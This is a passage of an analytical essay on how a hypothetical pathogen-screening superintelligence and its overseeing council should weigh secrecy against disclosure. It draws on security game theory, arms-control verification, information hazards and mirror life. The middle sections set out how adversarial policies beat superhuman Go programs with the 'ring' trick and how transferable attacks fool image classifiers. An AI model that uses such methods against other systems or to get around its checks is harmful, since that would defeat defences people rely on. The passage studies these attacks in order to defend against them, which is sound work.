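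An attacker who watches one town knows where both teams are if they use only two fixed pairs of towns, but if they use all six possible pairs, an attacker who sees one team still has to guess where the other is. Both plans cover each town equally often, so the council could publish how often it tests each town without revealing which plan it uses. The last plan does best because the watcher learns nothing from seeing a team that is always in the watched town. Xu and colleagues proved that no plan does better in their example.

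That plan requires the defender to know which target the attacker is watching. Xu and colleagues found that when the leak could come from any target, shuffling the patrols among as many combinations as possible was almost as good as the best plan. They tested their methods on data from security checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 patrols. A leak from a single target sharply reduced the defender's score. Planning for the leak cut the loss to about half of the loss under the usual method in the simulations, and to about 65 per cent of it on the airport data.

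In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) studied attackers who have already broken into a computer network and are moving towards a critical machine. The defender places detectors along the way. In a small example, the defender has one detector and can put it on any of four machines. Two short routes each pass through one of these machines, and a long route passes through the other two. An attacker who can see the detector takes a short route without it and succeeds with probability 0.80. An attacker who can't see it, and thinks it equally likely to be on any of the four machines, expects to succeed with probability 0.60.

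Much of this difference arises because Kouam and Rass don't let the defender randomise in their model. They think companies find random responses hard to carry out, but a guardian would not have this difficulty. If the defender tossed a coin to choose between the two short routes and announced that it was doing so, an attacker would succeed only 0.40 of the time on either of them and 0.35 of the time on the long route. Randomising in public would therefore protect this network better than hiding a detector that is equally likely to be on any of the four machines.

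Kouam and Rass also tested real systems. In the network of a warehouse robot called the MiR100, most attacks have to pass through a few bottlenecks. The best places for detectors, and the attacker's chance of success, were the same whether or not the attacker could see the detectors. In Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application with 33 points an attacker could reach and no single bottleneck, the best places depended on what the attacker knew. With five detectors, assumed never to miss, attackers succeeded 9 per cent of the time against the best placement and 27.5 per cent against a defender who guarded only the shortest routes.

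For the pathogen guardian, the few companies that make DNA to order resemble the robot's bottlenecks. If every attacker has to buy from them, the council can openly say that the guardian screens the orders. Sewage works are more like Unguard, since an attacker who knows where the teams will be can choose another town.

### Silence and bluff

Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier have made the fullest case for secrecy in this kind of game. Most of the earlier models recommended disclosure. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) asked whether a defender should disclose its defences correctly, falsely or not at all. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) modelled this choice over several rounds of attack in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*. They explain that truthful disclosure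 is best when attackers already know how strong the defender is, what its targets are worth and what its defences cost. Secrecy or lies can help the defender when attackers are unsure of one of these.

In one of their examples, the target is worth 20 to the attacker, who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the defender is weak. An attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender and one time in five against a strong one, so it is worth about 6.7 on average in the first case and 4 in the second. If an attack costs 2, the attacker always attacks, and if it costs 8, the attacker never does, whatever the defender says.

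When an attack costs 6, only a weak defender is worth attacking. The strong defender refuses to say how it is spending its money, although silence costs it 1 unit. The weak one copies this silence a third of the time and is honest otherwise. Three-quarters of silent defenders are then weak, so attacking one is worth 6 on average, the same as the attack costs. Since the attacker gains nothing on average, it sometimes leaves a silent defender alone.

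Silence works here because the attacker infers from it that the defender is more likely than before to be strong. Deception helps the defender in another version, where attackers don't know what patrols cost the defender. A defender who finds patrols expensive builds barriers instead and claims to have sent patrols. The trick works only once if attackers see the real defences after each round, but it can work in both rounds of the example if they never see them.

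These results hold only if attackers can be deterred, know the odds and reason correctly from them. They also depend on what attackers stand to lose, and the people Bostrom describes as beyond deterrence would accept almost any loss. When a game had several equilibria, Zhuang and colleagues kept those with the highest combined payoff for attacker and defender, which they admit may be unrealistic between enemies. A guardian also can't lie to attackers without lying to the public, because both read the same announcements.

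Zhuang and colleagues also describe a 2007 model by Powell in which the defender knows which of its targets are weak and the attacker doesn't. The defender spreads its protection as if it didn't know either, so that the attacker can't find the weak targets by watching where the guards go. This is a good reason for a guardian to hide what it knows about weaknesses. To do so, its teams have to keep visiting some well-protected towns, because sending them all to the weak ones would reveal which towns are weak.

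### Defences that work only if people know about them

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country. A deranged American general orders an attack without knowing about the machine, which the Soviets haven't yet announced. Green and Long (2017) open *Invisible Doomsday Machines* with the film because such a machine can deter only people who know about it.

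A guardian can deter people by threatening to punish them or by convincing them that they will fail. Threats are useless against someone willing to die in the attack, but even that person wants the virus to spread, and may give up or try something less dangerous if they believe it almost certainly won't. Both kinds of deterrence work only if attackers know that the defence exists.

Some defences stop working when attackers learn of them. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines clandestine capabilities as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long write that revealing such a capability lets rivals take countermeasures, while concealing it means that rivals go on underestimating the state's strength and the state gains no political advantage from being stronger. They dispute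 the usual view that states have little reason to reveal these capabilities. They argue that in a long peacetime competition a state is more likely to reveal one if it can be duplicated and if it is doubtful that the rival can respond.

The same two conditions sort the guardian's capabilities fairly well.

| Capability | What attackers could do if they knew of it | Reveal or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of every DNA order | Build their own equipment, which is slow and may attract attention | Reveal |
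| Tracing a virus to its makers | Try to disguise their work, without knowing whether they had succeeded | Reveal the ability, hide the method |
| Fast vaccine production | Very little, unless they knew which viruses it couldn't handle | Reveal the capacity, hide the gaps |
| Sensors concealed in particular buildings | Work somewhere else | Hide |
| Access to a group's messages | Change how they communicate within hours | Hide |
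| The purchases that arouse suspicion | Buy something else | Hide |

The council could move some items up the table by building duplicates. If the guardian had ten independent ways of reading a group's messages, it could reveal one to prove what it can do, and lose little when the group blocked that one. If it had only one way, it would have to choose between giving the warning and keeping the source.

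States can also use partial disclosure against their rivals. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, recommends that planners consider revealing just enough of a capability to make rivals spend money countering something they only partly understand. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of the American bomber force in the Cold War, which exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence. This is a risky model for a guardian, because a frightened state might hide its biological research from the guardian, which would leave everyone less safe. Revealing a capability may also help others copy it, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in a published exchange about Green and Long's article.

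### Rivals who fear the guardian

States outside the council worry instead that a system that can find any hidden laboratory might also be able to find their missile submarines. They have only the council's word that it won't. If they think the guardian will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack it first.

Hiding the guardian would avoid provoking rivals only while the secret held, and a rival might discover the project half-built because it would employ many people and use a great deal of equipment. Discovery would be most dangerous then, because the rival could still destroy the guardian and would have just learned that the council was hiding it. Announcing the project early would not be enough to prevent an attack, since a rival that can see its own defeat coming has as much reason to attack as one that only suspects it. The rival also needs an agreement that limits what the guardian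 may do, and a way to check that the council is keeping to it.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such agreements often fail. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another wants to stop it. Without an agreement, the first state stays closed to inspection and arms when it can, and the second may respond with an arms race or war. An agreement would let both sides avoid these outcomes, and the second state can reward the first for keeping to it. When the model is applied to a guardian, the first state is the council, the second is a rival outside it, and "arming" means turning the guardian against the rival.

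The agreement has to be transparent enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the reward that the cheater would lose, G is what it would gain by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment, because the rival finds out either when the attempt succeeds or when it detects it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

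Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival must be able to detect at least a third of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it must be able to detect at least 87.5 per cent. Faster arming therefore requires much closer inspection, which is a problem for agreements about software that its owners could change in an afternoon.

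Inspection also has to be safe for the state that allows it. Inspectors who check that the guardian isn't targeting submarines may learn where its computers are, which sensors it relies on and what it can't see. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would know enough to do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off. If the rival can't learn enough by its own spying, an agreement is possible only when the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to reassure the rival. In the example, suppose that inspections that detect more than 60 per cent of attempts would reveal too much. An agreement is then possible at the slower rate of arming, with detection between a third and 60 per cent, but not at the faster one.

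Distrust alone does not prevent an agreement in this model. If inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always agree on some level of inspection, however tempting it was to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, as when two blocs are each building a guardian.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases support the theory. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003 and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses.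 The most successful agreement of that period limited the building of large warships, which rivals could count by spying, without inspectors. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

They expect the trade-off to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian equipment, and for sites that hold other secrets. A guardian has nearly all of these problems. Satellites can see its data centres but can't tell whether a program inside is looking for viruses or submarines, and the same computers would hold its knowledge of how to make a deadly virus. In the model, a state that admits inspectors has to worry only about the rival that sent them, but a guardian's council would also have to worry that an inspector might pass the guardian's weak points to terrorists.

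Better technology may not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make it easier both to verify an agreement and to steal military secrets in the process. A council that wanted an agreement would do better to limit what inspections expose. It could keep the guardian's knowledge of viruses and its sensor locations on separate machines from the ones that show what the guardian is searching for, and look for ways to inspect the searches that reveal little else.

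## Whether superior capability removes the need to hide

The security arguments for hiding something assume that attackers could make use of it. A superintelligence might be so far ahead of its attackers that they couldn't, and the council could then publish the guardian's whole design. As an argument:

1. The guardian is far more capable than any attacker.
2. A system with so large a lead makes no mistake that its attackers could predict.
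3. Attackers can defeat a system only by predicting one of its mistakes.
4. Therefore attackers can't defeat the guardian, even if they know everything about it.

The third premise is false as it stands. In the example with two sampling teams and four towns, an attacker who has today's schedule succeeds even if the guardian makes no mistakes. The guardian has to hide its schedule and access codes however clever it is. The argument therefore supports, at most, publishing the design.

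*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent "efficient" relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The entry compares such an agent to the stock market. Share prices are often wrong, but someone who thinks they can reliably predict 10 per cent changes over a month is mistaken.

A reader's comment on the entry sketches a proof that any superintelligence would be efficient at everything: it is better than people at predicting errors, so it would already have predicted and corrected any error of its own that people could predict. But being better overall doesn't mean being better in every case. A system can predict far more of its own errors than people can and still miss one that they find. Arbital itself says that, outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe, there are no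 known agents whose every choice is at least as good as anything people can think of. For example, an odd move by a chess program far stronger than any human may just be a bad move.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The best evidence against the second premise comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could show a copy of KataGo any position and see how it responded, but they couldn't see its weights. They trained a second program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned only how to beat that opponent.

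Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. They then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played next. They trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the stones.

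The second attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, so a sevenfold advantage in computing did not protect KataGo. The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

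People could copy the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time, without a computer's help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people used the same method against several other programs, including FineArt. Keeping FineArt's code secret did not protect it, because attackers could learn the trick on an open program that had the same weakness.

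Openness hadn't exposed the weakness quickly either. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness. Still, because KataGo was open, researchers could run the search that found the weakness, and KataGo's developer could start repairing it.

Attempts to repair KataGo have had discouraging results. In December 2022 its training began to include a small share of games that started from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, but after further training it beat the repaired program in 47 per cent of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the last column of the table, the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

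| Defence | Attackers from before the defence | Attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | Original attacker never won | Won 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training the defender against it | Won a few per cent | Won 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the transformer | Original attacker won 2.5%, against a shorter look-ahead | Won 78% |

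The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the nine-round defender, won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when the defender examined 4,096. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring trick that human players would easily handle. The programs had learned to avoid particular rings without learning what made rings dangerous. Tseng and colleagues concluded that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack but hard to defend against an opponent who keeps looking for new ones.

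Another 2024 design, *ResTNet*, combined transformers with the older kind of network and significantly reduced the ring attack's success rate from about 70 per cent. In August 2026 KataGo's official training run also switched to transformers, which play more strongly. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable to the ring attack, so the switch alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone.

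A weaker player can also beat a stronger one in a more ordinary way, by starting from a better position. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), describes how Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, beat the AI KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a head start of two stones, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, which suggests he won it by playing well from a good position. Attackers of a guardian would often have a head start too, because they choose when and where to attack.

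How much of this applies to a guardian is uncertain. A general superintelligence could presumably notice that an opponent was playing strangely, read about the trick and play differently in the next game, which KataGo can't do. But Go should have been an easy case. KataGo is far better than people at the game, its opponents have a limited set of legal moves, and it trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win. A guardian would also probably use simpler programs to read millions of DNA orders and sensor signals, and those programs could have blind spots like KataGo's even if the guardian as a whole did not.

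The Go attackers needed many games against a frozen copy of the program. Attackers could get such a copy from published weights but not from a written description, so the Go results are stronger evidence against publishing weights than against publishing a design.

### What one fact about a defence is worth

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much attackers gain from learning only whether an AI system has a defence. The study used 181 image-recognition models and nine published methods of making changes to a picture that people don't notice but that cause a model to mislabel it. The attacker can't examine the target, so it works out the changes on a stand-in model and hopes the target makes the same mistake.

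On average, attacks worked better when the stand-in and the target both had defences or both lacked them. In one attack on a large set of photographs, the target mislabelled the following shares of pictures:

| | Target has no defence | Target has a defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-in has no defence** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Stand-in has a defence** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that its model has a defence, the attacker uses a matching stand-in and causes an error rate of 36.41 per cent. If the defender keeps its choice secret, its best plan is to choose at random, using the undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time. The error rate is then 36.07 per cent whichever stand-in the attacker picks. Occasionally leaving the model undefended helps because an attacker who has prepared for a defence does slightly worse against an undefended model.

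Secrecy improved this defender's result by 0.34 percentage points. Nine attacks were tested on two sets of pictures, and openness worsened the defender's result in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When attackers could also choose the best of the nine attacks, openness did not hurt the defender on one set of pictures and worsened its result by 0.18 points on the other.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, even when the defender reveals very little. However, an open defender in their setup has to announce which model it is using, and can't announce a mixed strategy instead. If it published the figure of 21.53 per cent and hid only which model it had picked on a given day, the attacker could still do no better than 36.07 per cent. As with the sewage teams, the defender could safely publish the odds but would lose by revealing the day's draw.

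Secrecy protects a model far more when attackers guess wrong about its defences. On the smaller pictures, the best attack that used an undefended stand-in model raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack that used a defended stand-in raised it by 17.19. But few people planning to attack a guardian would assume that it had no defences.

### Proof in place of secrecy

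A council that doubted its guardian's lead could try to prove that the design had no flaw of a certain kind. A proof covers every attack of the kind it describes, including those nobody has thought of, and it remains valid when attackers read it. AI systems now produce very large proofs that a computer checks step by step. People therefore don't have to trust the AI or even follow its reasoning, but they must still check that it proved the statement they wanted.

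*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the game-theoretic exploitability of a strategy as how much more the best possible opponent wins against it than the game is worth to that opponent. In the four-town example, sending the teams to a random pair of towns has an exploitability of zero, so the council can publish that policy. Secretly keeping one team in the first town raises an attacker's best chance from 1/2 to 2/3, so that policy has an exploitability of 1/6.

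*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exploitability exactly for the games it tests. Nobody can do this for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, but programs can prove things about parts of the board. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved problems about whether a group of stones can survive. The proof for each problem answers every move the opponent could make, so no trick can overturn it, but it settles only whether that group survives.

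The pathogen guardian is in a similar position, with some duties narrow enough for a proof.

| What the council would like to prove | Can anyone state it formally? |
|---|---|
| The software holds a shipment only on an order signed with an authorised key | Yes |
| The sampling schedule follows the published probabilities | Yes |
| Screening flags every DNA order that contains a sequence on a fixed list | Yes |
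| No small change to a sensor reading alters the guardian's verdict | Yes, if "small" has an exact meaning |
| Screening flags every order that could help to make a deadly virus | Not without a complete account of which sequences are dangerous |
| The guardian can tell whether a buyer means harm | No |
| The guardian does what the council intends | No |

Even where a property can be stated, proving it may take too much computing. Fenaux and colleagues note that defences with guarantees against altered inputs are often impractical for this reason. A proof about software also relies on the hardware working as described and on nobody bribing the officer who carries out the order.

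Intent is harder to determine, because two laboratories might buy the same equipment and the same DNA, one to make a vaccine and the other a weapon. No formula applied to their purchases could tell them apart. The guardian has to estimate each buyer's intent from incomplete evidence. More intelligence would improve the estimate but not make it certain, so the council still has a reason to hide which purchases arouse suspicion.

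The council could rely less on such judgements. AI agents act by passing values to software tools, such as the address for an email. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences for these agents, found that the most resistant systems restrict where each value may come from, since attackers can keep adapting to any program that screens for malicious text. The guardian could likewise release shipments only to addresses in the council's register of laboratories. The council could publish this rule, because no wording in an order could send a shipment anywhere else.

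### Two reasons to withhold the weights

Suppose the council somehow proved everything it wanted to prove, and the guardian had no exploitable flaws left. Attackers would then find no weaknesses by studying its weights. There would still be a reason to withhold the weights, because anyone who copied them would gain the guardian's abilities.

KataGo's makers publish its weights, so others can use its skill at Go without having to defeat it. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a company that sells analysis of Go games was using the strongest of KataGo's transformer networks about a week after their release in 2026. That use is harmless, but the pathogen guardian's weights would contain its skill at working out which mutations make a virus deadlier, and a copy could use that skill for whoever ran it.

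Proofs about the guardian would not constrain a stolen copy. The software around the weights limits the guardian to holding shipments on signed orders. A thief could run the weights under different software or retrain them to remove any remaining restraints. The council can't take back an ability once someone has copied it. Publishing the weights would also help outsiders less than they might expect, because people can't check for hidden behaviour simply by reading them.

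The argument from capability therefore fails for the guardian's weights, even if it succeeds for everything else. Its first premise is that the guardian is far ahead of its attackers, and publishing the weights would let them close much of that gap. Publishing the full training recipe would have a similar effect, but more slowly and only for attackers who could afford to follow it. A general account of the design would help attackers much less.

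The cost of computing limits who could use a stolen copy. If the guardian needs a large data centre, a lone person with apocalyptic motives could not run it, but a hostile state could. This protection would weaken as computing became cheaper, while the published weights would remain available.

### Attackers with AI of similar strength

The first premise can fail without any leak, because a rival state or company might build a comparable system. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that the capability gap between attacker and target predicts how often attacks on a language model's safeguards succeed, and forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models surpass them. This supports the capability argument when the attackers are people without AI, but counts against it when they have strong AI of their own.

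Against weak attackers, the council would withhold the guardian's weights mainly to keep them from gaining its abilities. An attacker who already has an equally capable AI would gain few new abilities from a copy, apart from whatever the guardian has learned about particular viruses and suspects. But such an attacker is much better able to find the guardian's weaknesses, so a private copy to practise on is more valuable to them, and protecting those weak points becomes the main reason to withhold the weights.

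Withholding them may protect those weak points less than the council hopes. Go programs built by separate teams shared the ring weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because the programs were all trained by self-play. A rival that trained its AI much as the guardian was trained could search its own system for flaws and try them on the guardian. The council could guard against this by having a second system, trained by a different method, check the guardian's most important decisions.

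The guardian could also attack copies of itself to find flaws before anyone else does. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. If the same ratio held for a guardian, it would have to use most of its security computing to search for its own flaws. Under Anderson's theorem, a rival of equal skill would gain as much as the guardian from an open design, so the guardian's advantage would depend on how much more searching it could do than the rival. A correct proof holds however much an attacker searches, even if the attacker is equally intelligent, as long as the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the people around it are true.

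## When knowledge is too dangerous to publish

Even if nobody could break into the guardian or trick it, some of what it knows would help people attack everyone else. For example, anyone who read the pathogen guardian's list of deadly mutations would learn about viruses, and no repair to the guardian would make that knowledge harmless. The council has to decide whether sharing such knowledge would make the world safer.

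### Four kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He names more than thirty kinds, from spoilers to nuclear blueprints. Four of them matter most to a protective superintelligence.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The guardian's list of mutations is a data hazard because a trained biologist could use it directly.

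An idea hazard is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable developer can often work them out, and just knowing that something is possible may help. If the guardian announced that someone could make a virus no vaccine would stop, skilled attackers would know that looking for one was worth their time.

An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. Attackers have many ways to do harm and don't know which would work best. If the guardian published a ranking of the threats that worried it most, they would have much less searching to do, even if every item had already appeared in a journal. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If the council made journals withdraw their papers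 on one family of viruses, attackers would know which family to study.

A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as the way an organisation arranges its work. A hostile state might learn how to run a weapons programme from a detailed account of how the guardian's laboratories assess new viruses, even if the account named no virus.

The council could withhold a dangerous sequence and still warn people about the virus. Warning people about an idea hazard without spreading it is much harder, because the warning contains the dangerous idea.

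### The argument for withholding

The argument for keeping an attack secret has four premises, and each is open to an objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The guardian has to know how an attack works in order to stop it | Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air, work against attacks that nobody has thought of, and whatever the guardian discovers may leak |
| Some attacks have no quick defence | People might still prevent the attack by not developing the technology, but they need to know why they should stop |
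| Publication spreads the attack faster than the defence | Some attackers know about it already, and others could not use it |
| Secrecy can hold until a defence exists | Attackers may make the discovery themselves, or an insider may sell it to them |

If all four premises are true of a particular attack, the council has a good reason to keep it secret until the defence is ready. The premises will be true of some attacks and false of others, so the argument can't justify a general rule of secrecy.

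A defender's own discoveries can hurt it. In military research, for example, a country may develop a new weapon, and its enemy may then steal or imitate the design and use it against that country. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster as a country's technological lead grows, perhaps because it can't hide technology more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. If so, a country that is already far ahead may be safer if it slows its research.

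The guardian's own research could create dangerous knowledge. It might find attacks that human biologists would not discover for fifty years, and until it found them there would be nothing to leak. It would have fewer secrets to keep if it looked only slightly further ahead than attackers could. But attackers with strong AI could also look far ahead, and the guardian would then have to study more of these attacks.

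### Why software and biology differ

Publication helps defenders more in some fields than in others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version's weights because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show how easy this was.

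Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often hold for software flaws, but only because of particular facts about software. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find them without help.

Nobody can patch the human body over the internet. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote. Even a good vaccine has to reach billions of people.

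Door locks have a similar problem. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the locks by hand, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Knowledge of an attack helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. Biology falls between nuclear engineering and software, because the sequence of a dangerous virus helps people who develop vaccines or screen DNA orders as well as people who want to make the virus.

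Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A state weapons laboratory might find the deadly mutations on the guardian's list by itself, and a fanatic with no training could do little with the list. It would be most useful to a small group that included a few trained biologists.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) report in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that the price of synthetic DNA has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002, while the number of people able to make a virus from it has grown from dozens to many thousands.

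The zone also depends on what the guardian publishes. A general insight is most useful to experts who had almost reached it themselves, while complete instructions help people with much less skill. The council would therefore have the most reason to withhold instructions, and could often publish the underlying science in general terms.

Researchers sometimes defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The council would likewise achieve little by hiding a discovery that university laboratories could still publish, so it would need a rule that journals and laboratories also followed.

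Shevlane and Dafoe compare only the effects of publication on security, leaving out other benefits such as new medicines and the public's ability to see what scientists are doing. Before withholding a discovery, the council therefore has to show that publishing it would help attackers more than defenders, and also consider what everyone else would lose.

### How fast attackers would have to be

A simple model shows when publishing an attack is safer than quietly repairing the weakness it exploits. The model is not from a published source, and its numbers are only illustrative.

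Suppose the guardian discovers an attack that nobody can yet stop. The danger lasts as long as attackers know the attack and no defence is in place. If the council publishes the attack, attackers learn of it at once, but scientists everywhere work on the defence and finish it in one year, so the danger lasts one year.

If the guardian works quietly, the defence takes four years, and there is danger only if attackers discover the attack during that time. The rediscovery rate, r, is roughly the chance per year that they do. The probability that they have found it after t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this up over the four years gives the expected danger:

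4 − (1 − e^(−4r))/r

The table also shows the result for a quiet repair that takes two years, where 2 replaces 4 in the formula.

| Rediscovery rate (r) | Chance that attackers find the attack within four years | Expected danger, four-year quiet repair | Expected danger, two-year quiet repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18% | 0.37 years | 0.10 years |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.70 years | 0.19 years |
| 0.15 | 45% | 0.99 years | 0.27 years |
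| 0.30 | 70% | 1.67 years | 0.50 years |
| 0.50 | 86% | 2.27 years | 0.74 years |

If the repair takes four years, publishing becomes the better choice when r is just above 0.15. At that rate, attackers will probably not find the attack before the defence is ready. But if they do find it early, the danger lasts for years, so secrecy still does no better than publication on average.

A faster repair makes secrecy much more attractive. If the repair takes two years, publishing is better only when r is above about 0.8. The council might halve the repair time by telling a few vaccine makers in confidence, although some might leak the secret. Even if leaks tripled r from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected danger would fall from 0.70 years to 0.50.

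The model leaves out factors that favour secrecy. It treats attackers as a single group, but publication informs all of them, while a rediscovery may inform only one, so a year of danger is likely to be worse after publication than after rediscovery. The model also measures how long the danger lasts. If attackers act as soon as they can, that matters less, and secrecy would be better at any value of r because they might never learn of the attack in time.

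The model leaves out other considerations that favour publication. A team working in secret may miss its deadline without anyone noticing, and outsiders can't point out that the supposed attack would not work. The guardian may not know when attackers have found the attack, so it can't reliably switch to publishing then. The model also treats r as constant, although AI may raise it, as the cryptography findings of 2026 suggest. The council would have to estimate r from how long past secrets lasted.

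The model's final assumption is that a defence is possible. If it isn't, publication makes the danger permanent and secrecy only delays it, so the remaining hope is that nobody builds the dangerous thing.

### Warning people early about mirror life

Scientists faced this problem with mirror life, hypothetical life made from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it.

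In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems with few natural predators to stop them. They thought countermeasures were very unlikely to be enough. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not pose extraordinary dangers.

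The warning about mirror life was an idea hazard, and it also drew attention to an unusually destructive possibility. But Adamala and colleagues judged that mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances, so hardly anyone was in the Goldilocks zone in 2024.

The people most likely to create mirror bacteria also meant no harm. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Some of the scientists who signed the warning had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria. They could not have persuaded their colleagues to stop without giving the reason. Szilard had the same difficulty in Bostrom's story about easy atomic bombs, but his explanation would have told people how to make a bomb, while nobody in 2024 could have built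 a mirror bacterium after reading the warning.

The scientists involved seem to have heeded the warning. In a 2025 article for Think Global Health, two of its signatories wrote that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February. This is good evidence about scientists who discuss their work openly, but it doesn't rule out a covert programme.

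The warning will also become more dangerous as the technology improves. An extremist group that would never have thought of mirror bacteria can now read about them. Adamala and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the technical barriers high, for example by preventing anyone from producing certain key components. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November, nobody had yet created mirror life, but scientists might be able to within 10 to 30 years.

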